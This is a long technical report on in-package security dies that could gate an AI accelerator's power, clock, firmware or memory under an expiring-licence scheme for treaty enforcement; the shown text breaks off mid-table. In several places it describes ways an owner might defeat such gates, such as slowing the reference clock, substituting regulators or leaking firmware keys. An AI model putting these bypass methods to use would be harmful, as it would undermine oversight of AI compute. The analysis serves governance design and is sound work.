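# Control points an in-package security die could hold over an AI compute die

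## The parts of an accelerator package and what a security die adds

An AI accelerator is a processor built mainly to multiply large tables of numbers, the operation that makes up nearly all the work of training and running modern AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Each accelerator is sold as a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies or chiplets, that sit close together on a shared base and work as a single device.

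Researchers who study how states could verify agreements about AI have proposed putting security hardware into or around this package. In one version, a small, separate security die, with a design open to every party to the agreement, would stop the compute die (the silicon that does the AI arithmetic) when permission to run had lapsed. To do that, the security die needs a control point, which is something that the compute die requires in order to work and that another die can supply or withhold. The circuit that supplies or withholds it is the gate. No known accelerator contains such a gate, so the evidence about gates comes from measurements on related hardware, from simulations and estimates, and in many places from inference about how chips work.

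### What the package contains

Nvidia's Rubin GPU, the company's current data-centre accelerator, is one example and is in full production. Nvidia counts 12 chips in each GPU. Two are compute dies, joined by a fast link of Nvidia's own design. Each compute die is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure (roughly 26 by 33 millimetres). Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack probem* gives 336 billion transistors for the GPU. 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, a second-hand article that predates the final specification, lists the other ten chips as two I/O dies and eight stacks of memory.

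The memory's speed supports the count of eight stacks. Each stack has 2,048 data connections under the current standard, HBM4, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that Nvidia recently lowered the rate per connection from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits per second. Eight stacks at the lower rate would carry about 19.7 terabytes per second, close to the 19.2 that Nvidia now specifies. Articles from before the change, such as Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026), give 22 terabytes per second.

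High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the model's weights, the numbers set by training, along with working data. Each HBM stack is a pile of thin memory dies on top of a base die, and everything that enters or leaves the stack passes through the base die. Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM, 36 per stack, and at full speed its compute dies could read all of it about 67 times a second. An ordinary circuit board cannot carry the number of connections this requires over so short a distance, so the dies and stacks sit on an interposer, a layer with wiring fine enough to join neighbours a few millimetres apart. A passive interposer contains only wires, while an active one also contains circuits, so it could hold a gate. Below the interposer is the substrate, a thicker and coarser board that spreads the connections out to the circuit board and brings the power in. The I/O dies hold the circuits for links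 that leave the package. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists three such links on Rubin: NVLink to other GPUs, NVLink-C2C to the companion CPU, and PCIe to the host computer.

The package's power draw is less certain. NVIDIA gives no wattage for a single Rubin GPU, but states that a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 of them, or 2.5 kilowatts each. That figure includes power for CPUs and network switches, so the package itself should draw less on average. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the previous generation's B200 at up to 1,200 watts. A reasonable estimate for Rubin is between the two figures, though its short peaks may be higher.

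AMD's MI455X, which went on sale in 2026 as Rubin's main rival, arranges these parts differently. According to Mynavi News' *AMD Instinct MI455Xを読み解く、HBM4と2nmでAI特化へ* (2026), its eight compute dies sit in two groups of four on top of two larger dies that hold cache memory and internal wiring. Those two dies sit on the interposer beside a pair of I/O dies and 12 HBM stacks. The connections to HBM are in the lower dies, so a compute die can reach memory only through the silicon beneath it, and its power and clock very probably arrive by the same route. A security die on AMD's interposer would therefore be next to the lower dies, whereas in Rubin's package it would be next to the compute dies it has to stop. A gate designed for one product may need a fresh design for the other.

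### From power-on to the first calculation

Large digital chips start up in much the same order, and Rubin presumably does too. The steps here come from general engineering practice, not from Nvidia's documentation.

The supply voltages, called rails, rise first. A large chip has separate rails for its logic, its on-chip memory, the circuits that drive signals off the die, and the HBM. Regulators on the board, or in some designs inside the package, convert a higher incoming voltage to the volt or less that the logic uses. The rails must turn on in a fixed order, because a powered circuit driving an unpowered one can force current through a path that cannot handle it. Each regulator signals that its output is steady before the next one starts. Any component that supplies or switches a rail can also withhold it, which makes **power** a control point.

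The compute die also needs a **clock**. A small oscillator, usually on the board, sends the package a slow, very regular signal called the reference clock, often at 100 megahertz. Circuits on the compute die lock a faster oscillator to this signal to produce the gigahertz clocks that drive the arithmetic units. Digital logic changes state only when its clock ticks, so a die with full power but no clock computes nothing.

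While the rails and the clock settle, a reset signal holds the die's circuits in a known starting state. When the signal lifts, a small processor on the die runs the boot ROM, a short program that the factory permanently fixed into the silicon. The boot ROM fetches the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and loads it only if the manufacturer's cryptographic signature on it is valid. Petrie and Aarne point out how much depends on this firmware. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly has between 10 and 40 small management processors, one of which can reach everything on the GPU, including the memory controllers. **Boot and firmware**, together with the reset line and the management signals a server uses to slow or stop its chips, form another control point.

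The firmware still has to make the memory usable by trying timing settings on thousands of connections until data crosses each one without error. Then the host computer loads a program and a model, and the compute dies fetch the first numbers from HBM and do the first multiplication. **Memory access** is the last control point on the path.

A compute die needs power, a clock signal and memory for as long as it works, but it needs its firmware image only when it boots. An accelerator that has already booted could run for months before it needed the image again. A gate that controls only the firmware must therefore also be able to force a restart, or a lapsed permission will have no effect until the owner switches the machine off.

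### Why a separate die

Suppose two rival states agree to limit the training of large AI models and want the accelerators themselves to enforce the limit. A gate that blocks prohibited training would be hardest to remove if it were inside the compute die, but a state that did not control the chip's design would have trouble trusting it there. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators now in use, and its designs are trade secrets. Its government's rival would have to worry that Nvidia had left that government a way round the gate, and that the gate could secretly be used to turn off foreign data centres. Inspection could not settle either worry, because nobody outside the company can check 336 billion transistors against a design they have never seen. A neutral inspector might help, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it extremely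 difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust.

A small security die can be inspected more thoroughly than an accelerator because it does little, hardly needs speed, and can have its whole design published without revealing trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne consider this especially useful where the accelerator itself is untrusted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Petrie for a circuit that does the core of the job with fewer than 40,000 transistors. It checks a licence (a signed message permitting some further use) and counts down the use that remains. A real security die would also need a processor, a random number generator, a trustworthy clock and some protection against attack. Even with a thousand times as many transistors as Petrie's circuit, it would have about one for every 8,000 in Rubin.

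Publishing a chip's design is not enough, because the factory might build something else. Petrie and Aarne suggest scanning randomly chosen chips and comparing them with the published design. They also suggest fitting three processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and settle disagreements by majority. They concede that using more suppliers makes it more likely that one is compromised and its part is used for sabotage.

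Petrie, Aarne and their co-authors call their scheme flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. ARIA, the British government's speculative research agency, commissioned the work. Each AI chip would go into a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and an open-source "guarantee processor", which would stand between the chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor could watch the data going in and out, then sign a statement that, say, a model took less than an agreed amount of computation to train, without disclosing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules set by whomever the parties choose, from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. One proposed rule comes close to a plain gate: the guarantee processor must install a firmware update at regular intervals, for instance every three months, or it will block the AI chip. If someone breaks into the enclosure, sensors trigger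 the erasure of the secret keys and, if the parties so choose, blow many microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.

Petrie and Aarne allow for the guarantee processor to be built as "a standalone chiplet, or as a part of another die", and also consider a plug-in device, a replacement network card and a position directly on the data path. If the logic is inside the main die, an attacker finds it harder to interfere with its signals, which never leave the die, and a smuggler cannot divert chips before someone adds the guard. But this option needs a great deal of help from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts, to push older ones out of frontier work. A separate chiplet is not a quick retrofit either, because it needs a new package and the cooperation of whoever assembles it.

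The enclosure is the part most open to doubt. If the aim is only to verify past use, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough for tampering to leave traces, because inspectors can check for them. If the aim is to constrain a state that might openly break its commitments, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker gets through, while still letting out more than a kilowatt of heat. Petrie and Aarne judge that nation states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at a cost per device that nobody can yet estimate. Ansari concludes, by analogy with nuclear inspection, that the right standard for treaties is that tampering leaves traces.

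Ansari also objects that a single guarantee processor, though easier to protect than scattered circuits, is a single point of failure, and that no published work shows how much performance an accelerator loses when all its traffic passes through one. He says there are no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms of this kind. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures power from outside the accelerator and does not block anything.

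A security die that only starts and stops the compute die does less than a guarantee processor. It does not have to read the accelerator's traffic, so it avoids the performance concerns that doing so would raise. But it also has no information about the computation, so it can refuse permission to run without being able to distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted workload such as weather forecasting.

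### Dies that already manage other dies

Commercial packages already contain one die with authority over the rest. AMD (2024) calls it the anchor. This central chiplet manages power and heat for the whole package, handles errors and acts as the root of trust, the component that the security of all the others depends on. When a chiplet fails, the anchor may isolate it and try to repair it without restarting the system. When a chiplet dangerously overheats, the response can be limited to that chiplet or to the group that shares its power supply.

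AMD also allows for dies from other companies. Its white paper describes connecting them through UCIe, an open standard for links between chiplets, and commits AMD to supporting the standard's management services, which include security, power management and boot. The designers of a security die could therefore reuse existing wiring and message formats.

AMD's arrangement differs from a treaty gate in who is in charge. AMD's own anchor manages an outside company's die, whereas a security die would put an outsider in control of the maker's main product. AMD's scheme also assumes that all the dies cooperate. In one of its power arrangements, a specialised chiplet keeps its own power budget and only notifies the anchor of what it needs. This works well between partners but would be useless against a chiplet whose maker meant to cheat.

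### Physical dependence and logical obedience

In logical obedience, a compute die halts because its own circuits or firmware respond to a stop signal, much as a driver stops at a red light but could drive through it. In physical dependence, the die halts because it lacks something it needs, as a car stops when it runs out of fuel, whatever the driver intends.

The difference between a stop signal and physical dependence matters here mainly because the compute die's maker isn't trusted. The maker could add a few logic gates that ignore the stop signal under some secret condition, and even a careful audit of the security die would not find them, because they are on the compute die. With physical dependence, the audit can concentrate on the security die and the wiring between the two.

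A security die that withholds the clock or power stops the compute die only if the compute die has no other source. The compute die might have its own oscillator that keeps it running without the reference clock, or a second path that supplies current to the same circuits. Anyone who claims that the compute die physically depends on the security die has to show that no such backup exists, and the manufacturer is best placed to hide one.

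A security die could stop a compute die from calculating by withholding its firmware, but firmware is information and can easily be copied. Petrie and Aarne raise the same problem with designs that lock the firmware with a secret key. An attacker who obtains the key once can unlock every device, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

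## What a gate must do and how to judge one

A gate has to stop a compute die whose owner may want it to keep running. The owner can open the server, cut wires, feed false signals into the package and practise on spare units for months. Petrie (2025) writes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an off-switch should prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. The main opponent he considers is a secret project with about a billion dollars and skilled hardware engineers. The harder case is a state that openly tries to unlock the chips it holds.

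Suppose an attack takes one engineer a week per package. Unlocking 10,000 packages would take about 200 engineer-years, which is too slow for most smugglers. But Petrie and Aarne expect that a state in open breach of a treaty might assign thousands of experts to finding flaws. With 2,000 people doing the physical work, the state could then unlock all 10,000 packages in five weeks. Against a state, each package has to be very slow to attack or likely to break during the attack.

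The gate must also let permitted work run, and even a low rate of mistakes can disrupt a large training run. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 Nvidia GPUs and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or nearly nine times a day. If a gate wrongly stopped each package once a year, and each stop interrupted the run, it would add about 44 interruptions a day. To add only one a day, the average package would have to go 44 years between wrong stops.

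Owners also need protection from whoever designs the gate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider having two rival blocs build the protective hardware for each other's chips. They think this could work for a tamper-proof enclosure but probably not for the processor that handles licences, because one bloc could plant a flaw there and later use it to restrict the other's chips.

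### Verification and enforcement

Verification gives the other parties evidence of what a chip has done, while enforcement prevents the chip from doing certain things. They have to withstand different opponents. Petrie and Aarne argue that a state subject to verification will cheat only in secret, because an open refusal would reveal what the other parties wanted to know. A secret operation might involve hundreds of specialists, but it would have to escape detection through random inspections, foreign intelligence and leaks by its own staff. For verification, it is therefore enough that tampering leaves traces.

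Enforcement has to work after the state has expelled the inspectors, when a broken seal no longer matters. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the flexHEG idea, sets the strictest standard for this case. It requires that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. Petrie and Aarne accept a lower standard, that bypassing the mechanism should not be worthwhile for most actors.

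Enforcement also concentrates power. Petrie and colleagues note that a rule built into hardware prevents violations without anyone having to detect and punish them, but that it also gives whoever sets the rule easy control over other people's machines.

Where inspectors have access, unplugging the hardware is a simple alternative to a gate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes disconnecting a whole data centre from its main and backup power, which outsiders could probably confirm from its power draw and perhaps from thermal images. An operator could also unplug only the AI servers, with cameras or visits to confirm it. A gate adds little when inspectors can see that the servers are unplugged. It is most useful for chips that inspectors cannot reach, so it should be designed for open defiance.

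### The authorisation loop

Every gate needs a rule for when to close. Petrie (2025) describes a loop that could drive any of them, whether the gate controls power, clock, firmware or memory. His own version puts thousands of copies of the loop on the compute die, but a security die could run a single copy:

1. When the security die powers on, its usage allowance is zero and the gate is shut.
2. The security die generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and sends it out of the package. The owner forwards it to the authoriser.
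3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
4. The security die checks the signature with the matching public key, which the factory has wired into its circuits, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. If both checks succeed, the security die raises the allowance by a set amount and opens the gate.
6. The allowance runs down while the compute die is in use. The owner can repeat steps 2 to 5 at any time to top it up.
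7. If the allowance reaches zero, the gate shuts.

The owner carries all the messages but gains nothing by altering or reusing them, because a changed licence fails the signature check and an old one contains the wrong nonce. Petrie uses 128-bit nonces and estimates the chance that a new one matches any past licence at about one in 10^25, even with a million chips in use for five years. The security die holds only a public key, so an attacker who dissects it finds no secret with which to forge licences. The authoriser's private key is the more valuable target, and the parties would have to share control of it.

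Starting the allowance from zero at power-on also stops the owner from reusing an old one. If the security die stored the allowance in ordinary non-volatile memory, the owner could copy the memory when the allowance was full and restore the copy whenever it ran low. The drawback is that every power cut erases any remaining allowance.

Moving the loop to a separate die changes some details. Petrie suggests that a small processor on the accelerator could collect the nonces and deliver the licences. If the security die is holding the compute die's power off, that processor is off too, so the security die needs its own connection to the server. The allowance also needs a ceiling. As Petrie describes the loop, each licence adds to the total, so an owner who obtained ten daily licences in one afternoon would hold ten days of permission. A limit built into the security die would prevent this.

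A random nonce also does not identify the chip that produced it. An owner with 1,000 registered accelerators and 100 smuggled ones could submit nonces from any of them. If the authoriser grants only 1,000 licences a day, the loop limits how many accelerators run but not which ones.

A simpler design, in which the accelerator runs until the authoriser sends a "stop" message, fails because the owner controls what reaches the package and can unplug the network cable. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable form of remote off-switch, since the owner can block a stop signal but cannot forge a valid licence. With the loop, the accelerator stops if no new licence arrives.

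Parts of this already exist commercially. The think tank CNAS (2024) notes that some products use hardware operating licences, and Ansari gives the example of Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features after purchase. CNAS adds that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against a determined opponent.

### What to count, and how much to allow

Petrie's on-die circuits can subtract one from the allowance for each operation they let through. A separate security die cannot observe those operations, so it must count elapsed time or something that flows through its gate, such as energy, clock ticks or bytes of memory traffic. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in packages with several dies, similarly notes that any chiplet acting as the central security authority has only the information that the package's internal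 network passes to it.

Time is the simplest choice, but the security die needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier design that relied on firmware alone and used clock cycles as a stand-in for time. Its example licence of 10^15 cycles lasts about six days at 2 gigahertz. If a security die counted ticks of a 100-megahertz reference clock instead, the same licence would last 116 days. An owner could double that by swapping in an oscillator that runs at half speed, and might avoid losing performance by doubling the compute die's clock multiplier. A security die could guard against this by checking the outside clock against its own oscillator. Petrie recommends comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree.

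Suppose an allowance has a ceiling of 24 hours, the owner's server renews it every hour, and the latest renewal was at 11:30 on Monday. If the authoriser decides at noon to refuse all further licences, the compute die stops at 11:30 on Tuesday. It stops at the same time if the authoriser is willing to keep granting licences but a network failure at noon cuts off the data centre, because the security die cannot distinguish a refusal from an outage. The ceiling therefore limits both how long a refused chip keeps running and how long a lawful owner's chip can run during an outage.

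Renewing less often makes the tradeoff worse for the owner. If the server renewed only when two hours were left, an outage at that moment would stop the chip two hours later, while a chip that had renewed just before a refusal would still run for 24 hours.

The right length for the allowance depends on what the parties want to stop. With a 24-hour allowance, a refusal on day 60 of a 90-day training run ends the run on day 61, but a refusal on the last day comes too late. With a 90-day allowance, the authoriser might not be able to stop such a run once it had begun. Petrie (2025) suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact by satellite link or by carrying a storage device to the site. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also allows for licences on physical media. The files would be small, since a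 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes and one request from each of 100,000 packages comes to 1.6 megabytes.

This cushion lasts only while the power stays on. A storm that cuts both electricity and communications would reset every allowance to zero, and the site could not restart until licences arrived. A small battery to keep the security die's counter powered would help, but it would be another part to protect and inspect.

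### Six tests for a gate

The same six tests apply at each control point. The most important is whether the gate relies on physical dependence or logical obedience. A gate relies on physical dependence if the compute die would stop even if its maker had designed it to cheat. Some gates rely on both. For instance, a security die can physically remove a signal while circuits on the compute die determine what happens next.

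Speed of stopping is the time from the gate's closing to the last useful calculation. When a 24-hour allowance runs out, an extra minute hardly matters, and a sudden stop could destroy a lawful owner's unsaved work. Speed matters much more if the gate also responds to tampering. Petrie and Aarne put the response time of active tamper sensors at around a millisecond, and a gate that took seconds to act would waste the sensors' speed.

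A gate may also stop a chip completely or only slow it down. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, argue for slowing chips down, since a shutdown also halts harmless work and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an Nvidia A100 GPU running language models and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting one of these memory resources to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, well under a millisecond. An 80% cut would still leave 100,000 accelerators doing the work of 20,000. Ansari reports a RAND proposal in which an expired licence cuts a GPU to 1% of its performance, which would leave the same 100,000 doing the work of 1,000.

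The effect in Ma and Forzani's simulations also depended on the task. Slowing the on-chip cache cut performance by 80% when the model was generating text, but barely affected it when the model was reading a prompt. Shrinking the cache hurt prompt reading but barely affected text generation. An owner facing only one of these limits could choose work that avoided it. Their restrictions also require changes to the compute die, and they assume that attackers cannot alter the chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a chip without a licence still run small or pre-approved jobs, but a gate that cannot distinguish between jobs could not offer that.

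A gate should also fail closed, which means that the compute die stops when the gate loses power, contact or authorisation. If the security die has to send a signal to block the compute die, an attacker who destroys the security die gets an unrestricted accelerator. If the compute die instead needs a continuous supply from the security die, the same attack leaves the accelerator useless. The drawback for the lawful owner is that an ordinary fault in a cheap security die can then disable a very expensive package.

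The next test is what the compute die could use instead, including backups the maker built in and any the owner could add. Petrie (2025) points out that the features on the newest chips are too small for the most common circuit-editing tools, which cut and rewire with a beam of ions. Wires between dies are much coarser, so an attacker would probably find it easier to work on the connection between a security die and a compute die than inside either one.

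The last test is how much power, area and delay the gate adds. A gate that carries the compute die's whole supply and loses 1% of it would add 20 watts of heat to a 2-kilowatt package. A gate on a data path delays everything that passes through it. Williams and colleagues report an average performance loss of about 4% from security checks on traffic between the dies of a 64-core processor, though accelerators move far more data. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that buyers would accept a price increase of 1% to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong backing from top leaders.

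### Three levels of cooperation

How well a gate does on these tests depends partly on how much the compute die's designer will help. With package access, the gate's builder can add a security die and route connections through it, but cannot change the compute die or its firmware. With interface help, the designer also supplies documents, signatures or keys, such as a map of which contact carries which signal, the permitted voltage range, or a signature that the boot ROM will accept. With built-in support, the designer changes the compute die, for example by removing a backup oscillator or adding a circuit that will not run without the security die. Built-in support offers the strongest gates but takes longest, because it must wait for a new chip design.

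Williams and colleagues review designs that use package access to control ordinary chiplets. An active interposer blocks the chiplets' forbidden memory requests, and the chiplets themselves need no changes. But the interposer's designer has to know the position of every contact on every die. For a commercial accelerator, that information belongs to the company that designed the dies, so even the lowest level of cooperation tends to require some help with the interface.

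The company that designs the compute die usually controls the package too. Williams and colleagues note that a single vendor designs nearly all the chiplets in existing packages of this kind, and a second company manufactures them. The manufacturer works to the vendor's design and cannot add another company's die on its own. Williams and colleagues expect packages that mix dies from several companies to become common, but today **any gate inside the package needs the compute die designer's consent**. That designer is Nvidia for Rubin and Huawei for China's Ascend accelerators.

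A government could try to compel that consent, or a company might see a reason to give it. Petrie (2024) suggests that chip makers might accept a licensing mechanism if it allowed them to sell to customers that export controls would otherwise bar them from selling to.

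## Gating the power supply

Withholding power stops a compute die regardless of what its maker has hidden in the logic, because no circuit can compute without power. The main obstacle is that a large compute die draws more than a thousand amperes at less than one volt, and a power gate must either carry that current itself or control another component that does.

### From the rack to the transistors

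A data centre feeds its racks with alternating current at 400 to 480 volts. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) describes the steps that follow. Power supplies in the rack convert the input to direct current at 48 to 54 volts. Regulators on the server board lower this to 12 volts and then to the core voltage, now 0.6 to 0.8 volts, which feeds the compute die's logic. The last regulators normally sit beside the accelerator package. Their output crosses the circuit board, enters the package from below and passes through the substrate and interposer to a metal grid on the die.

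At a given power, a lower voltage means a higher current. A die that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amperes. In *AIの未来は「電力」で決まる*, the technology writer 大原 (2026) gives Rubin a maximum of 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on the version, so each of its two compute dies probably uses at most about 1,000 watts.

The heat a current produces grows with the square of the current. If the path from the regulator to the die has a resistance of 0.1 milliohm, it loses 1,250² × 0.0001, or about 156 watts, as heat. The voltage also drops by 0.125 volts along the path, so the regulator has to put out 0.925 volts for the die to receive 0.8. If the same power crossed the path at 1.8 volts, the current would be 556 amperes and the loss about 31 watts. An integrated voltage regulator (IVR) inside the package would then convert the 1.8 volts to 0.8.

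The IVR's own losses offset much of this saving. Zahner and colleagues list peak efficiencies of 82% to 94% for published designs. At 90% efficiency, an IVR supplying 1,000 watts would turn 111 watts into heat, and the extra power it draws would raise the path loss to 38 watts. The total of 149 watts is only slightly less than the 156 watts lost without an IVR. At 2,000 watts, the loss would be 374 watts with an IVR and 625 without one, so IVRs become more attractive as chips use more power.

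Server makers can also shorten the path by mounting the regulators on the back of the circuit board, directly under the package. Zahner and colleagues report that this cuts the resistance by up to a factor of 19, to as little as 5 to 7 microohms. At that resistance, a current of 1,250 amperes would lose 8 to 11 watts. The regulator's location matters for a gate because an owner can replace a regulator on the back of a board with ordinary repair equipment, but has to open the package to reach an integrated voltage regulator (IVR).

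### How a regulator works

A resistor could reduce 12 volts to 0.8, but it would waste 93% of the power. A switching regulator avoids most of that waste by connecting and disconnecting its input very quickly:

1. An upper switch connects the input to an inductor, which is a coil that resists sudden changes in current. The current through the coil rises gradually.
2. The upper switch opens and a lower switch connects the coil to ground. The current keeps flowing to the chip but gradually falls.
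3. A capacitor at the output stores charge and smooths these rises and falls into a nearly steady voltage.
4. A feedback circuit compares the output with a target and adjusts how long the upper switch stays closed in each cycle.

In an ideal regulator, the upper switch is closed for a fraction of the time equal to the output voltage divided by the input voltage. That fraction is about 7% when converting 12 volts to 0.8 and 44% when converting 1.8 volts to 0.8. One such circuit typically handles 25 to 40 amperes, so a 1,250-ampere supply needs roughly 30 to 50 of them in parallel.

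The security die could gate power through two of the regulator's inputs. The enable input turns the regulator on or off. The voltage command sets the target voltage and usually comes from the accelerator, which raises the target to run faster.

An IVR does the same job with smaller parts because it switches faster. Board regulators switch about a million times a second, and IVRs at least ten million times. Some IVRs, such as switched-capacitor regulators, have no coil. These charge several capacitors in series and then reconnect them in parallel, which divides the voltage by a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1. The circuit fits on ordinary silicon, but it needs another stage for fine adjustment.

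### The silicon needed to carry the whole supply

The most secure arrangement would put the main regulator inside the security die, so that all current to the compute die's logic passed through audited silicon. Whether this is feasible depends on how much current a regulator can deliver per square millimetre. Zahner and colleagues collect published figures, which include the area of the coils and capacitors. Dividing 1,250 amperes by each figure gives the area that a security die would need.

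| Published regulator | Voltage conversion | Amperes per mm² | Area for 1,250 A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched-capacitor, capacitors on the die, 16 nm (2025) | 3 V to 1 V | 5.67 | 220 mm² |
| Switched-capacitor, deep-trench capacitors, 32 nm (2014) | 1.8 V to 1.1 V | 3.37 | 371 mm² |
| Switched-capacitor, capacitors on the die, 28 nm (2017) | 3.2 V to 0.95 V | 1.16 | 1,078 mm² |
| Switched-capacitor, separate ceramic capacitors, 65 nm (2023) | 4.2 V to 1 V | 0.38 | 3,289 mm² |
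| Coil in the package, 22 nm (2022) | 1.8 V to 1.2 V | 0.1 | 12,500 mm² |

A lithography machine can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres. The best design would therefore need a security die a quarter of that size, and the worst would need nearly 15 full-sized dies. The best figure comes from a test circuit that delivers 7 amperes from 1.23 square millimetres. A full supply would take about 180 copies sharing the load evenly, which is much harder than building one. At the circuit's peak efficiency of 90.6%, the copies would add about 104 watts of heat.

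The security die's position is a bigger problem. Suppose it sits beside the compute die and sends current to it through the interposer, where fine wiring is often only about a micrometre thick. A solid copper layer of that thickness, 33 millimetres wide and 10 long, has a resistance of about 5 milliohms, so 1,250 amperes would cause a drop of more than 6 volts. Ten such layers would still drop 0.64 volts, most of the supply. The substrate's thicker copper might carry the current, but routing it out of the interposer and back adds losses and gives an attacker a coarser wire to tamper with.

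The regulator could instead go underneath the compute die, as part of an active interposer. To fit within the compute die's footprint, it would need to deliver about 1.5 amperes per square millimetre, which only the top two designs in the table manage. One of them uses a 32-nanometre process, which more factories could supply than the newest processes. But a security die that covers several hundred square millimetres and has to match the compute die's electrical needs would be harder for a rival state to inspect than a small, simple one. Using identical regulator cells would make inspection easier, but inspectors would still have to check that every copy matched.

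A single security die that carries the whole supply is therefore physically conceivable but implausible as an addition to an existing accelerator. Regulators designed for the circuit board don't change this. AmberSemi (2026) announced one that delivers 1,000 amperes from a 20 by 24 millimetre module, or about 2 amperes per square millimetre, and expects volume production in 2027. ETN's *AI-prosessoreiden virta pakataan alle sokeripalan tilaan* reports a similar density for Infineon's new module, which peaks at 320 amperes. Both are company figures. The modules are 1.7 and 5 millimetres thick, respectively, which is too thick to fit between a compute die and its interposer.

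### Regulators are moving into the package

The industry's plans to put regulators inside the package, though not motivated by security, affect how practical a power gate would be. Intel's Ponte Vecchio, a 600-watt GPU made from 47 pieces of silicon, already had coils for its regulators in the package. Each coil carried up to 8 amperes, so a 1,250-ampere supply would need more than 150 of them. Early in 2026 Intel presented work on integrated regulators for 5-kilowatt GPUs, according to 大原, who expects accelerators to reach 3.7 kilowatts in 2027. SemiAnalysis reports that Intel also plans to embed regulators in the small bridge dies that connect neighbouring chips.

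SemiWiki reports that TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, included integrated regulators in its 2025 plans for AI packages and has developed a compact inductor for those regulators. Embedded capacitors are further along, and *Empower Introduces High-Density Embedded Silicon Capacitors* (Empower Semiconductor, 2026) describes parts for embedding in a processor's substrate that are already in mass production.

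A start-up, PowerLattice, is developing a separate regulator chiplet. It reported selling $86 million of shares in October 2026 and claims that its chiplet cuts a processor's total power demand by more than half. Nexithon Technologies' *PowerLattice's $86M Bet* (2026) notes that the company demonstrated the chiplet on its own load emulator and has named no customer. If such a product succeeded, it would be a good place for a gate because it would already be a separate die, possibly from a company other than the compute die's maker, and the accelerator's whole supply would pass through it.

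Rubin doesn't appear to have anything comparable. The 12 chips reported to be in its package are all compute dies, I/O dies or memory stacks, so board regulators presumably supply its core current at close to its final voltage.

#### The 73.7% result

Building regulators into an active interposer might improve the power supply as well as secure it. In *Design Flow for Active Interposer-Based 2.5D ICs*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2020) designed a 64-core processor based on the open RISC-V instruction set and simulated two versions of it. The first had four regulator chiplets on top of a passive interposer. The second had an active interposer containing the four regulators, the network linking the chiplets, and circuits that check memory requests. The largest voltage drop between the regulators and the chiplets was 106.3 millivolts in the passive version and 27.9 in the active one. Williams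 and colleagues cite this result in their case for a security-enforcing interposer, which they think a trusted domestic factory could make with a mature process such as 65 nanometres.

The comparison doesn't show what in-package regulation gains over board regulators, because both versions had regulators in the package. Park and colleagues also had to analyse the two interposers with different software. They attribute part of the improvement to the chip-design tool used for the active version, which laid out the power wiring better than they could by hand. The embedded regulators also took longer to settle, at 223 nanoseconds against 125 for the chiplets.

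The simulated processor is also very different from an AI accelerator. It draws about 9.6 amperes at 0.9 volts (8.6 watts), less than a hundredth of the 1,250 amperes considered here. Its main compute chiplets draw about 0.4 amperes per square millimetre, compared with nearly 1.5 for a full-sized die at 1,250 amperes. It uses ordinary external memory instead of HBM. Its voltage analysis assigns each chiplet a current but does not appear to test sudden changes in demand, which are the harder problem for an accelerator.

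The interposer contains only the regulators' switches and control circuits. The coils and capacitors are separate chiplets on top, taking up 6.3 square millimetres for every 2.5 amperes. At 1,250 amperes, they would cover about 3,100 square millimetres, more than three full-sized compute dies. At the embedded regulators' efficiency of 78.3%, delivering 1,000 watts would also produce 277 watts of waste heat. The result supports putting regulators beneath modest chiplets, but is weak evidence that the same design would work under an accelerator.

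### Four ways to gate the supply

A security die can control the main current without carrying it. The table compares four arrangements. The times and heat figures are estimates for a 1,250-ampere die, and the rest is inferred from how power circuits work.

| The security die... | Why the compute die stops | Time to stop | Heat from the gate | What could replace the supply | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
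| contains the main regulator | Physical dependence | Under 1 microsecond | About 100 W | Current fed in through exposed contacts | Interface help and a new package |
| commands a separate regulator | Physical dependence on the regulator, which must obey the security die | Under 1 microsecond in the package, about 10 on the board | Almost none | A substitute regulator or a forged command | Package access and help from the regulator's maker, usually also interface help |
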